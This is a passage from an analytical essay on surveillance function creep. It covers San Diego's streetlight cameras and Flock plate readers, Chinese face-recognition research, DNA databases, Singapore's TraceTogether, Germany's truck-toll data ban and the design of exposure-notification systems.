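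Ubicquia offered to keep the footage available to the police for free, and Mayor Kevin Faulconer accepted. The city had bought the system to count cars and pedestrians, but Voice of San Diego reported that the traffic data stopped on 30 June and that the system had become "exclusively a tool for local police". The mayor's office said the police would request footage only for serious incidents involving bodily harm, and that staff would tell the council within 24 hours.

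In September, after months of public criticism, the city announced that it would deactivate the cameras until the council passed rules for them. The *Union-Tribune* says the system "went dark" that summer. But according to Goodman and Paul, the city apparently couldn't disable the cameras without turning off the lights, and Ubicquia would not fix this until the city paid what it owed. The police may have lost access while the devices kept running. In either case, the city had made its street lighting depend on equipment it could not fully control.

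### A second network, built for the police

The dispute led the council to unanimously back a first draft of a surveillance law in November 2020 and to pass the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022. According to the public broadcaster KPBS (2024), the ordinance gave city departments a year to list their surveillance technology, hold community meetings and get the council's approval for each item. A new Privacy Advisory Board would also review the technology.

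Meanwhile, pressure to bring the cameras back was growing. In June 2022 a grand jury found "no valid privacy concerns" in the police's use of the streetlights and urged the city to restore it immediately. Todd Gloria, by then mayor, reminded residents of this in *Smart Streetlight Program to Enhance Public Safety Moves Forward* (Gloria, 2023) and backed a police plan for 500 new streetlight cameras with licence plate readers.

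The council approved the plan in August 2023 and the contract that November. San Diego Police Department's *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023) reports that discussion lasted nearly eight months, compared with a few minutes for the 2016 lights. Ubicquia signed a five-year agreement to supply the cameras, with Flock Safety providing the plate readers as a subcontractor. This second network was plainly a policing tool from the start, rather than energy-saving equipment, so it fails the first test for function creep.

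In January 2024, soon after the ordinance came into use, the council voted 6–2 to narrow it, as Gloria wanted. According to Axios (2024), the majority complained that the law required reviews of harmless things such as key cards for city staff. In December 2025 the police signed a one-year contract for another Flock platform, Nova, without taking it through the ordinance's review. They told Axios that Nova was exempt and that they had never used it (*San Diego police quietly signed new Flock tech deal*, 2026). The Privacy Advisory Board had not known about the contract.

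### What did the police get from it?

The police had a substantial case for the plate readers. The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* (2025) credits them with supporting 269 arrests that year and helping recover 259 stolen vehicles and 12 firearms. They also helped police investigate nearly a third of the city's 28 homicides and find four missing people. By October 2026, Police Chief Scott Wahl was citing more than 900 cases. He said that removing the cameras would make crimes harder to solve, and Gloria said that elected leaders "shouldn't be making life easier for criminals".

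These figures cover cases in which officers used the readers, including any they would have solved without them. Officers made more than 244,000 searches in 2025 to advance 361 cases, or about 676 searches per case. The readers cost about $2 million a year to run, or roughly $7,400 for every arrest they supported, a price that could be reasonable for a murder but too high for a stolen car.

The police also pointed to a drop of more than 20% in vehicle theft between 2023 and 2024. But the readers only came into use during 2024, and a drop in one city is weak evidence without a comparison with similar places that had no readers. Council members didn't dispute that the technology was useful. Sean Elo-Rivera, one of its firmest opponents, said he would not deny its effectiveness "if you are watching everyone, all the time".

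The readers could also hurt innocent people. The Daily Signal's *You're Being Watched* describes a San Diego man who spent nearly a month in jail after police misinterpreted an accurate Flock image and connected the vehicle he was riding in to an attempted carjacking. The camera had photographed that vehicle 23 seconds after officers tried to stop the suspect about five miles away. To be in both places, it would have had to travel at nearly 800 miles an hour.

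### One search, hundreds of agencies

Flock's customers can open their cameras to one another, so an officer in one town can search plates recorded in another. More than 6,000 agencies use its license plate readers, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). A 2015 California law lets agencies within the state share this data but forbids sharing it with federal or out-of-state agencies. San Diego's own rules were stricter and allowed other agencies access only on request, to investigate specific crimes.

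The state law has an obvious weak point, because a California agency can search on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports that San Francisco's police found 299 such searches over about a year, made through a regional intelligence centre. The police said this was 0.005% of all searches of their data, which implies a total of about six million. But each improper request also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, so the 299 requests led to at least 158,000 searches of other departments' records.

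Search logs from the small town of Tiburon included the reasons officers elsewhere in California gave for their searches. Local News Matters found that Santa Clara police had entered "DEA assist", a reference to the federal drug agency, 100 times, and that three other departments had mentioned federal warrants. The town's own audit had missed many of these agencies. In October 2025, California's attorney general sued El Cajon, a city next to San Diego, for allegedly sharing data directly with federal authorities and with police in more than two dozen other states.

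It is hard to establish how much of this was for immigration enforcement. San Francisco's police said the federal agencies they had identified did not include immigration enforcement, while Mission Local (2026) names the drug agency and the Internal Revenue Service. San Diego's largest known lapse came just as the city was setting up its plate readers. Between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024, outside agencies accessed its data nearly 13,000 times without authorisation, according to Tamrat, a reporter for the *Voice & Viewpoint* newspaper. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026) lists Border Patrol and ICE among those agencies. Gloria blamed a configuration error and said it had let in agencies within California. Neither account gives the number of these accesses that concerned immigration.

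The police said they had never shared plate data for immigration purposes. Until May 2025, they had shared data with eight federal and out-of-state agencies in cases of serious crime such as human trafficking. They then stopped on the advice of the state's justice department, except for one later search for an out-of-state agency, which a supervisor caught. If this is right, no one had shown that San Diego's data was used for immigration purposes, as many residents feared it would be. But residents could not easily check, and the 13,000 searches gave them a reason to doubt assurances about who had access.

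### Why the council changed its mind

In November 2025, the Privacy Advisory Board recommended that the police stop using license plate readers unless they adopted dozens of new rules. The police agreed to accept or consider most of them, but a council committee voted unanimously to disregard the recommendation to stop. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reports that in December, after hours of mostly hostile public comment, the full council voted 5–3 to renew the readers and 6–2 to renew the streetlight cameras. In the summer of 2026, a majority again voted to continue the Flock contract.

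Fear of federal immigration raids then turned several council members against the readers. In October 2026 Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly supported the readers, said many people worried ICE was using them and families were afraid of being separated. Kent Lee, another former supporter, cited similar fears and the need to save public money. PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026), also a repost from the *Union-Tribune*, reports that five members opposed the readers by 21 October. That was a majority of the nine-member council, but Gloria still wanted to keep the cameras, and overriding his veto would take six votes.

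The sixth vote came from a scandal about a different kind of misuse. On 12 November, *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026) revealed that the department had tracked one of its own officers and a woman he had met on a domestic violence call. Investigators suspected the two of having a sexual relationship. Internal affairs staff searched for both their cars in August 2025, though some coverage gave the impression that the officer had tracked the woman himself. The search did not show the cars near each other, but location data from his patrol car later placed it at her home.

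The department said its policy allowed such searches and that it had used the readers in six misconduct investigations. An officer who exploits a crime victim ought to be investigated, but the woman was not accused of anything, and the city had presented the readers as a way to solve crimes. The department's weekly audits checked that each search had a valid case or incident number. This shows that officers recorded a reason for the search, but not that the public would accept that reason.

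Councilman Raul Campillo, who had defended the readers a year earlier, withdrew his support the same day and demanded an audit. Marni von Wilpert followed. Gloria announced that he would not veto a decision to end the programme, saying that "safeguards alone are not enough" once the public had lost trust. A majority had already opposed the readers before the scandal, but afterwards the mayor could no longer block it.

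On 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to stop using Flock's plate readers. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that the council also voted 5–2 to stop using the streetlight cameras. Two members evidently wanted to keep the cameras without the plate readers, like the middle group of voters in Volokh's example.

### Who paid at each step?

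| Date | What changed | Setting up | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Police begin using the lighting project's footage | Nothing new, since the $30 million loan had already paid for the cameras | Covered by the lighting project |
| July 2020 | Traffic data stops, but police access continues | Nothing | Nothing, since Ubicquia offered the footage free |
| 2024 | New cameras and plate readers | $3.5 million | About $2 million a year |
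| November 2026 | The council ends both | Nothing, since Ubicquia removes the cameras free | Nothing |

The first two steps fit the cost argument well. In 2018 the police only had to write some rules to gain a citywide camera network. Installing the 500 later cameras cost about $7,000 each, so 3,000 at that price would have cost $21 million. The police would hardly have needed so many, and the later equipment was different, but even a much smaller network would have required a budget request and probably a public argument.

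The 2024 step fits less well, because San Diego paid full price for a network meant for policing. That second network would have cost roughly $13.5 million over five years. In 2020, the police were reportedly willing to find $7 million to run the old network for a few years. By then the department wanted cameras enough to pay for them, as the rival explanation requires.

But the lighting project may have helped to create that demand. Before 2018 the police had never seen a video from these cameras, and by 2020 they had used them in more than 200 investigations. When Gloria argued for the new network, he cited murders that the old one had helped to solve. The first network worked as a free trial that made it easier for the police to learn what cameras could do and probably made them value cameras more. Volokh's advice to ask what experience a proposal would give the government applies here.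 Still, thousands of agencies bought Flock's readers without first having streetlights like San Diego's, so the city might have bought them anyway.

### What made it possible to switch off?

The 2026 shutdown was much more orderly than the one in 2020. By noon the day after the vote, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down. The city kept footage that officers had already saved as evidence and arranged for Flock to delete the rest. Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras for free, and the city expects them to be gone by 1 February 2027, according to *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026).

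The city didn't face several of the usual obstacles to dropping an installed system. It could end the service without losing its street lighting or paying for removal. Keeping the readers also meant spending more money, as in Fort Wayne and Wylie. In 2020, by contrast, free footage had given the city a financial reason to keep the police connected.

The ordinance made it politically easier to act. Because the council had to review each technology every year, opponents didn't need to persuade anyone to put the subject on the agenda, and the council president only had to move the review from December to November. TRUST SD, a coalition formed during the fight over the first cameras, was ready to use the opportunity. But the council had renewed the readers at the previous review, eleven months earlier. Members changed their minds this time because of the immigration raids and the internal affairs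 searches.

San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a network of Flock's licence plate readers. KPBS counted 20 places that voted to disable, reject or end Flock's technology in 2025, and other cities followed in 2026, but Flock has 6,000 or more customers. San Diego's council also renewed dozens of other police surveillance technologies on the night it ended the use of plate readers. As of December 2025, neighbouring Chula Vista was also using Flock and let its police keep plate records for a year, compared with 30 days in San Diego.

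## How often does this happen, and is the installed system the cause?

The famous cases are a poor guide to how often convenience systems end up being used for coercion. San Diego's streetlights are well documented because people fought over them for years, while reporters and courts have nothing to record about a city whose new streetlights have only ever saved electricity.

Suppose 1,000 towns install camera streetlights, newspapers write about 20 of them, and the police have used the footage in 15 of those 20. A reader relying on the newspapers would put the rate of police use at 75%. With the same coverage, the true rate could be 1.5%, if the police used no other town's cameras, or 11.5%, if they also used the cameras in another 100 towns without anyone finding out.

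### What would a fair sample look like?

A researcher would have to choose the systems before knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every contract for camera streetlights that American cities signed over a five-year period. The researcher would then follow all of them for the same length of time and look for coercive use in police records and access logs, not just in the press. The follow-up would need to be long, because London's police began using the congestion charge cameras against ordinary crime 12 years after the charge started, and a ten-year study would have missed it.

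Even a reliable rate would not show whether the lights led to police surveillance without a comparison to similar towns that never installed them. If police came to watch the streets through cameras in 10% of towns with the lights and 8% of towns without them, the lights would account for only about two percentage points.

A study that measures how often this happens may exist, but the closest recent research had other aims. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from six countries, including Flock's plate readers and a police platform for monitoring Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They selected only systems that already did surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so a convenience system that stayed harmless would have been excluded. Maxim Dedyaev's *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* includes a system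 that had the conditions for a drift towards control and did not drift. However, he chose all six of his cases for their use in testing his theory, so they can't give a rate either. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) were surprised that so few people had tried to study creep.

### Three rival explanations

The authority might have wanted the power anyway and paid full price for it. If so, similar authorities with no installed system should build their own and end up with the same coercive use about as often. If the installed system's lower cost is the cause, they should do so less often, and the gap should be widest for uses of modest value, such as finding uninsured drivers. Within a single place, cost is the likelier cause if the reuse follows a fall in price while the government and its aims stay the same. In the case of the American Medicaid records, the change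 of government seems the likelier cause, since the records had been available for years before a new administration wanted them.

A crisis could also have caused both the system and its reuse, as the pandemic led to both China's health code and the wish to restrict movement. It helps to compare places that had the same crisis but no such system. If they imposed similar restrictions by other means, the crisis was the main cause. A use that depends on a crisis should also fade when the crisis ends, whereas a cheap system can attract new uses even without one. London's cameras show some of both patterns, since police gained bulk access after car bomb attacks, but that access later spread to ordinary crime.

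Another possible explanation is that the convenience was a pretext. If so, we would expect the police to have had access from the start, or to have asked for it almost at once, and the buyer to have paid extra for functions that the stated purpose did not need. A long delay before the first police request, as in San Diego, is evidence against a pretext.

Sania and colleagues' cases offer some support for the first two rival explanations. Governments or vendors justified four of the six systems as public safety measures from the start, and a security crisis preceded at least three. The two exceptions are Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud, and Sfera, which Sania and colleagues describe as the Moscow metro's payment system. That looks like a mistake, since the payment service is Face Pay and Sfera is the surveillance system. If so, none of the six began as a convenience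 system.

### Police purchases and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether unrest in China leads the police to buy face recognition, and whether having it reduces later unrest. They matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. The systems they studied were bought for policing, rather than installed for convenience and later used by police.

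When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police in places with more unrest might have been planning to buy anyway, so the economists also used the weather. Local weather can affect whether a protest happens in a city on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, but it has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy months later. When the economists counted only the unrest that weather predicted, they found a larger effect, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

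To test whether the installed system is the cause, the paper uses weather that usually brings more unrest. Such weather increased unrest less where the police already had more face recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past police purchases of face recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and the same increase in face recognition and cameras together cut it by about half. Police forces also hired fewer officers in the year after buying face recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The cost argument would predict this if the software replaced some patrolling.

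Public banks, hospitals and schools had also bought face recognition, and their purchases provide the closest thing to a test of civilian systems. Beraja and colleagues repeated their analysis with these purchases to check whether technically advanced local governments, rather than police technology, explained the drop in unrest. They found a reduction of only about 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

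If civilian face recognition automatically strengthened political control, the effect should have appeared in this test. But the test leaves out private systems such as Alipay, and a hospital camera could help the police find a fugitive without affecting protests. The estimate for police purchases is also imprecise, with a standard error about half its size, so the true difference between police and civilian systems could be smaller than it looks.

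Policing also influenced commerce. In the two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers. Part of the technology behind paying by face may therefore have grown out of police spending.

The results give some support to the first rival explanation by showing that police pay for new technology soon after they feel a need for it. The weather was close to random, but the police forces that had bought the most face recognition may have differed from the rest in ways the economists could not measure, which limits the results. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

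### When someone else pays for the system

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) comes closer to testing the effect of price. China's police ministry proposed the Golden Shield Project in 1998 to make policing more effective. Its first phase connected population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the local police received an alert and could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

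The central government paid for most of the project, so counties acquired a new capability at little cost, though at different times. Xu compared changes in spending and arrests between counties that had a completed system and those that did not.

Security spending, excluding the cost of the project itself, rose 3.6% to 11.6% more in counties that finished the first phase early. Xu treats the two figures, which come from different statistical methods, as lower and upper bounds. In the camera phase, pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, a large increase given that the average was only 0.13 per county. The difference remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common.

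Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties with completed systems. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its opponents has to spend money keeping everyone reasonably content, and that once it can find the most determined opponents, arresting them costs less.

The spending result is the weaker of the two. Xu inferred which places had finished early from a list of about 40 prefectures that the ministry honoured in 2006 for excellent work, and police in those prefectures may have been more ambitious to begin with. The other result is less exposed to this problem, because the ministry spread the camera pilots fairly evenly across provinces and past political arrests did not predict which counties it chose. However, the prisoner records come from a US congressional commission's database, which misses some cases.

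By 2017 the gap in arrests had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but the data don't show which. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, accepts that digital surveillance can help rulers identify opponents in the short run, but is more doubtful that it can predict and prevent dissent across a whole society.

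Both Chinese studies support the claim that greater capability leads to more coercion, and Xu adds that this can happen when the money comes from another budget. Neither shows that convenience systems lead to coercion, because the police were the intended users of every system found to have an effect.

### Burglars in the DNA database

DNA databases show how a system widens over a longer period, although these too began as police tools. When Denmark created its database in 2000, police could register only people charged with certain serious crimes, such as murder, sexual assault and arson. That autumn, police on the island of Bornholm had a burglary problem. They were not allowed to register burglars, but Bøge and Lauritsen describe a loophole that let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene.

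A new laboratory method could extract DNA from the cigarette butts and drink bottles that burglars often left behind. The police stored these traces. When they charged someone with burglary, they took a blood sample and compared it with the database, but did not add the person's profile to it. An early match led to 44 counts of burglary and theft against one man, and most other districts copied the method. By 2004, the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all other profiles combined.

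Parliament followed in 2005, when it let the police register people charged with burglary and most other crimes that carry a prison sentence. The database grew from about 400 people in January 2001 to more than 110,000 by 2017.

Norway's database also grew, with a considerable expansion in September 2008. *It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009) examines that growth as a case of function creep, using government documents, parliamentary debates and interviews rather than a statistical comparison. A judgment by the Supreme Court of Norway (2020) includes the argument that the country's rules had come to set "a very low threshold" for keeping someone's profile.

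Connecting Denmark to other European Union countries' DNA databases was a later and much harder step. Member countries had agreed to let their police forces search one another's databases by August 2011, but some had no database, and some governments struggled to find a majority for the necessary laws. National profiles overlapped only partly, which risked false matches, and much of the software could not communicate with other countries' systems. Five years after the deadline, the network was only partly working and Denmark was not yet fully connected.

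The cost argument fits both episodes. The Bornholm police needed only a laboratory method and a loophole, and their idea spread across the country within a few years. The European network had the backing of governments and EU law, but expensive and incompatible software delayed it.

Civilian collections can also be put to new uses without reaching the police. In 2018, Norway's parliament allowed researchers to use blood samples from newborn screening for unrelated epidemiological studies. *Scientific citizenship's youngest domain* treats this as function creep because the samples had been taken to help newborns.

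### Do systems drift towards control?

Dedyaev's 2026 study of American welfare is one of the few to compare the same systems over time. It examined six state and county programmes at a total of 14 points in time and asked, among other things, who bears the cost of the software's mistakes. In a supportive system, the government may pay for help somebody did not need, while in a controlling one, an innocent person may lose benefits.

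The changes that happened without outside pressure tended towards control. Dedyaev attributes this partly to what agencies can count. New York's labour department claimed publicly to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but could not document the figure when the state's auditors asked. An agency that helps a family avoid a crisis has no such number to announce unless someone measures it. An impressive fraud figure therefore makes the coercive use more valuable to the agency, even if its costs stay the same.

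Reversing a shift towards control can be slow and expensive. After a single administrative decision, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to make automatic fraud findings against roughly 40,000 people. According to *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, undoing this took nine years of lawsuits and new legislation, and a $20 million settlement. But Washington State made its foster care system more supportive with two ordinary laws in four years. Los Angeles County's homelessness programme did not drift towards control, despite a tight budget and a predictive model that used data from several agencies.

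Dedyaev coded every case himself and acknowledges that the cases may leave out changes that caused little conflict, because conflict produces more documents. MiDAS was used to look for fraud from the beginning, so it is better evidence that a controlling system can be hard to remove than that a convenient one will become controlling.

### How strong is each link?

| Claim | Support | Main reason |
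|---|---|---|
| An installed system makes coercive use cheaper | Strong | Police in London and San Diego gained camera networks for a small fraction of what new ones would have cost |
| Greater police capability leads to more coercion | Moderate | Xu and Beraja and colleagues find this with different data and methods, but only in China |
| Convenience systems sometimes become coercive | Strong | London's congestion charge, San Diego's first streetlight cameras and Google's Location History all pass the three tests |
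| The installed system made the difference | Moderate in some cases, weak in others | It probably did in London in 2015 and in Henan, but Medicaid shows how much can depend on what a government wants |
| Convenience systems usually become coercive | Unknown | The known cases are a selected group, and civilian face recognition in China had no clear effect on protest |
| Coercive use is hard to reverse | Mixed | Michigan took nine years, while San Diego cut off nearly all police access within a day of its council's vote |

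The fourth grade is the most debatable because it depends on what an authority would have done without the system. The best evidence comes from London, because few other authorities have estimated what the alternative would cost.

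## Which safeguards have held?

One mayor's decision gave London's police a network of charging cameras. German interior ministers and police chiefs have asked for the country's truck toll data many times since 2005, but they still cannot legally have it. Both systems record vehicles to collect a charge, but the German records have much stronger legal protection. Other operators have relied on a promise, on software that keeps data from officials, or on deleting the data before anyone asks for it.

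### A promise: TraceTogether

Singapore's TraceTogether was one of the first contact-tracing systems of the Covid-19 pandemic. Phones running the app exchanged short-lived pseudonyms over Bluetooth, and people could carry a small token instead. When someone tested positive, the health authorities asked for all the pseudonyms that person's phone had collected, and could turn them into phone numbers and identities. Hoepman (2021), in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*, therefore classes the system as centralised.

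Singapore's government had told the public that it would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data too. Tan (2021), the minister of state for home affairs, answered in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that the police could obtain "any data" under the Criminal Procedure Code, the country's general law on investigations. Ministers confirmed that the police had already obtained TraceTogether data in a murder case.

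A day after Tan's answer, two other ministers assured parliament that the police would use the data only for serious offences. On 8 January the government admitted its "error in not stating that data from TraceTogether is not exempt" from the Code, in a statement on the website of Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). By this account, the police had always had this power and the government had failed to mention it. Even a sincere promise can fail this way if the people making it haven't checked who else can legally demand the data.

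The government argued that it would be wrong to deny the police the data completely when public safety or justice was at stake. That argument is hard to answer after a murder, since the records already exist and may identify the killer. But contact tracing relies on people carrying the app or token. Anyone who wants to avoid the police has a reason to leave it at home, and if they do, health officials can't use it to trace their contacts.

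The law that followed in February limits police use to seven categories of crime. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) lists these as killings and life-threatening injuries, terrorism, kidnapping, serious sexual assault, weapons and explosives, drug offences that carry the death penalty, and dangerous escapes from custody. The limit overrides every other written law, including the Code. An official who misuses the data faces a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. The law narrowed police powers, because the police could previously request the data for any criminal investigation, but it still allowed them more access than people had been told they would have.

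It is hard to say whether the episode put people off. By 1 February, more than 80% of the population had downloaded the app or collected a token. But that total still includes anyone who later switched the app off or stopped carrying the token, so it can't be used to detect a loss of trust.

### A statute: Germany's truck tolls

Germany charges heavy trucks for each stretch of motorway they use. The operator, Toll Collect, records the number plate, the route, and the place and time of payment. Inspectors may also record a picture of the truck and the driver's name. Anyone with all of this data could reconstruct a driver's movements. The original toll law allowed the data to be used only to collect and enforce the toll.

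This wording was first tested in August 2003, when a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of toll records in a case about a stolen container truck with a Toll Collect device on board. The court read the ban narrowly, in the light of the rules that let investigators obtain telecommunications data. The federal data protection commissioner then suggested a clarification, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence forbidding any "transmission, use or seizure" of the data under other laws.

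The sentence added to the toll law matters because other laws would have given the police access to the data. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) found in *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005) that the general data protection act, on its own, would have allowed the transfer for prosecuting crimes and even minor regulatory offences. The toll law overrode it because it was more specific and parliament had amended it more recently.

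Pressure to lift the ban came almost at once. In 2005 a truck driver killed someone with his vehicle, and prosecutors could not use the toll data to investigate. The interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, proposed opening the data to the police, and the chairman of a police union called this sensible (Gewerkschaft der Polizei, *Freiberg*, 2005). The research service thought the ban might raise constitutional doubts if toll data were the only way to solve a murder, but saw no sign that this was such a case. It still suggested that parliament consider adopting the general act's exceptions.

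The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, opposed a similar plan in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*. It argued that even a search of a very short period would return records on tens of thousands of uninvolved people, who might then have to explain where they had been. It also pointed out that the police already solved more than 90% of capital crimes.

Attempts to loosen the ban continued for at least another decade. In April 2007 the government confirmed that the interior ministry was drafting a bill to do so, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2007). The Local's *Friedrich* (2013) reports that a later interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, raised the demand again in coalition talks. In June 2017 the justice minister of Baden-Württemberg proposed allowing access for the most serious crimes, with a judge's approval. His counterpart in Rhineland-Palatinate,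 Herbert Mertin, replied that this would break a promise to citizens, according to DW's *Traceable on the autobahn?* (2017).

### What the police did without the toll data

One investigation shows roughly what the ban cost the police. From 2008, somebody was shooting at car transporters on German motorways, and by September 2012 the police had counted 700 attacks on these and other vehicles. The federal criminal police had no access to the toll data, so they rented plate readers and set them up at seven motorway sites. The rental cost €33,915 a month, according to a government answer to parliament, *Kennzeichenerfassung und Funkzellenabfrage im sogenannten Autotransporter-Fall* (Bundesregierung, 2013).

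The plate readers deleted their records every ten days unless the police had reports of another attack. Investigators saved about 3.8 million licence plates from 14 days and also compared about 593,000 mobile phone records. They arrested a driver in June 2013. Renting the readers for the whole operation, just over six and a half months, would have cost about €226,000.

Hundreds of shootings justified that expense. Up to September 2013, the federal criminal police had not used plate readers in any other investigation. This roughly fits the cost argument, since without a ready-made network, the police paid only for a coercive use that they valued highly. A ban on reuse can therefore discourage routine surveillance even if it doesn't stop a determined investigator.

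But the ban is only part of the explanation. In 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the police may not record plates without a specific reason or across the whole road network. Other systems also grew while the toll records stayed closed. Some state police forces ran their own plate readers. *Scanning von Kfz-Kennzeichen* (Korte, Behrens and colleagues, 2014), by opposition members of parliament, describes a Bavarian network at 12 sites that affected around eight million people a month and produced only 500 to 600 genuine matches. According to a later question in the Bundestag, the government had also legalised automatic plate checks to enforce driving bans on diesel cars.

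The head of the federal criminal police, Jörg Ziercke, cited the transporter case as a reason to open the toll data. Korte and colleagues thought it a poor example because years of conventional detective work had come first. In November 2014 the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, ruled out giving the police data from a toll he was planning for cars. His ministry had its own reason to refuse, because drivers would be less willing to accept a toll they thought would track them. In London, by contrast, the mayor was responsible for both transport and policing.

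### The German law in 2026

The most recent amendment to the toll law, the *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), took effect in December 2025. It leaves the 2004 wording unchanged and adds no access for criminal investigators. Toll Collect's *Data protection* states that investigators can't have the data for any purpose, and that they would be disappointed by how little the company stores.

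But the records are becoming more detailed. The amendment prepares for drivers to pay through a phone app instead of a device in the truck. During a journey, the phone will send status data to the operator every five to ten minutes, according to the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2025). Inspectors will be able to see when and where that status changed over the previous ten hours. This is meant to make paying easier and catch toll evaders, but it would also make the data more useful to the police if parliament ever lifted the ban.

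### A technical limit: exposure notification

In April 2020 Google and Apple announced a contact-tracing design that kept the list of contacts on each person's phone. Apps had to use Bluetooth in the background to detect other phones, and Apple would not allow this for apps with a different design. The two companies built most of the functions into their operating systems and let approved health apps use them.

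Hoepman describes the process, which works as follows.

1. Each day *d*, a phone creates a random key, *K<sub>d</sub>*.
2. For each interval *i* of 10 to 20 minutes, it calculates an identifier from that key, *I<sub>d,i</sub> = f(K<sub>d</sub>, i)*, and broadcasts it over Bluetooth. The formula *f* is public, but nobody can link the identifiers to one another without the key.
3. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive and delete them after about 14 days.
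4. If the owner tests positive and agrees, the phone uploads its own recent keys to the health authority's server.
5. Other phones download these keys, recalculate the identifiers and look for matches among those they have stored.
6. If a phone finds a match, it estimates the risk from the length of the contact, the signal strength and other details. The app can then warn its owner, without telling the health authority.

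Using keys keeps the uploads small. With ten-minute intervals, a phone broadcasts 144 identifiers a day, or 2,016 in two weeks, but has to upload only 14 keys.

If the police wanted to know who had been near a murder victim, the authorities in Singapore could turn the pseudonyms from the victim's phone into names. But a server for exposure notification contains only the keys of infected people who agreed to share them, and no record of whom they met, so a court order for everything on it would not produce a list of contacts.

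Hoepman argues that this protection depends more on Google and Apple than on the design. A health app could secretly report each match to a central server, along with the user's identity, because the system requires consent to release a phone's keys but not to check for matches. The police could then mark the murder victim's phone as infected and wait for the phones that had been near it to report a match. A government could also place Bluetooth transmitters outside a clinic or a gay bar and find out which phones had been there.

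The companies limited apps to six rounds of matching a day, which would make such searches slow, but Google allowed some accounts a million rounds for testing. The companies could also refuse to approve a malicious app. Hoepman doubts that this is enough, since both have given way to governments before, for example when Apple moved Chinese users' cloud data to servers in China. He also objects to putting the function in the operating system, because people can delete an app but can only switch off a system function, and the code stays on the phone.

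These scenarios describe possible uses, so they don't meet the second test for function creep. Hoepman's examples of actual reuse involve centralised systems, Singapore's and Australia's COVIDSafe. Australian intelligence agencies had collected COVIDSafe data "incidentally". Copying what Singapore's police did would have been much harder than sending a request under an existing law. A government would have needed an altered app, the companies' approval or submission, and enough people using the app, and it could then have looked back only about two weeks.

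The safeguard that kept this information from the police also kept it from health authorities. They could not see who had met whom, which made it harder to learn how the virus spread, and a person who received a warning could ignore it. Singapore's government credited TraceTogether and its other digital tools with cutting the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than a day and a half.

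### Purpose limitation in practice

General data protection law is weaker than the German toll ban because it has to cover almost every use of personal data, including police work. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a national law authorise the use of data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for, if this is necessary and proportionate for aims such as national security or criminal investigation. A separate EU directive governs what the police then do with the data.

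Germany's constitution also requires the legislature to define precisely the purpose of any personal data the state compels people to supply, and it bars officials from stockpiling identifiable data for undecided uses. The research service concluded that this rule allows a complete ban on reuse. The rule does not always require one, because parliament may restrict privacy for an overriding public interest.

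Even where the police have an exception, having to invoke it can slow them down. The wait for a minister's certificate delayed London's bulk transfer of camera data by about three years, and the certificate recorded who had authorised the change and on what grounds.

Data protection law can do more by preventing unnecessary collection, because the police cannot later ask for records that were never kept. Korte and colleagues cite 2014 reports that one German company had installed about 200 plate-reading systems in car parks that year. Suppliers advertised them partly as a way to gather customer data. The data protection authorities in Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein were sceptical. Car parks usually had working barriers that already made sure people paid, so the operators did not need to record plates.

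### Expiry, deletion and removal

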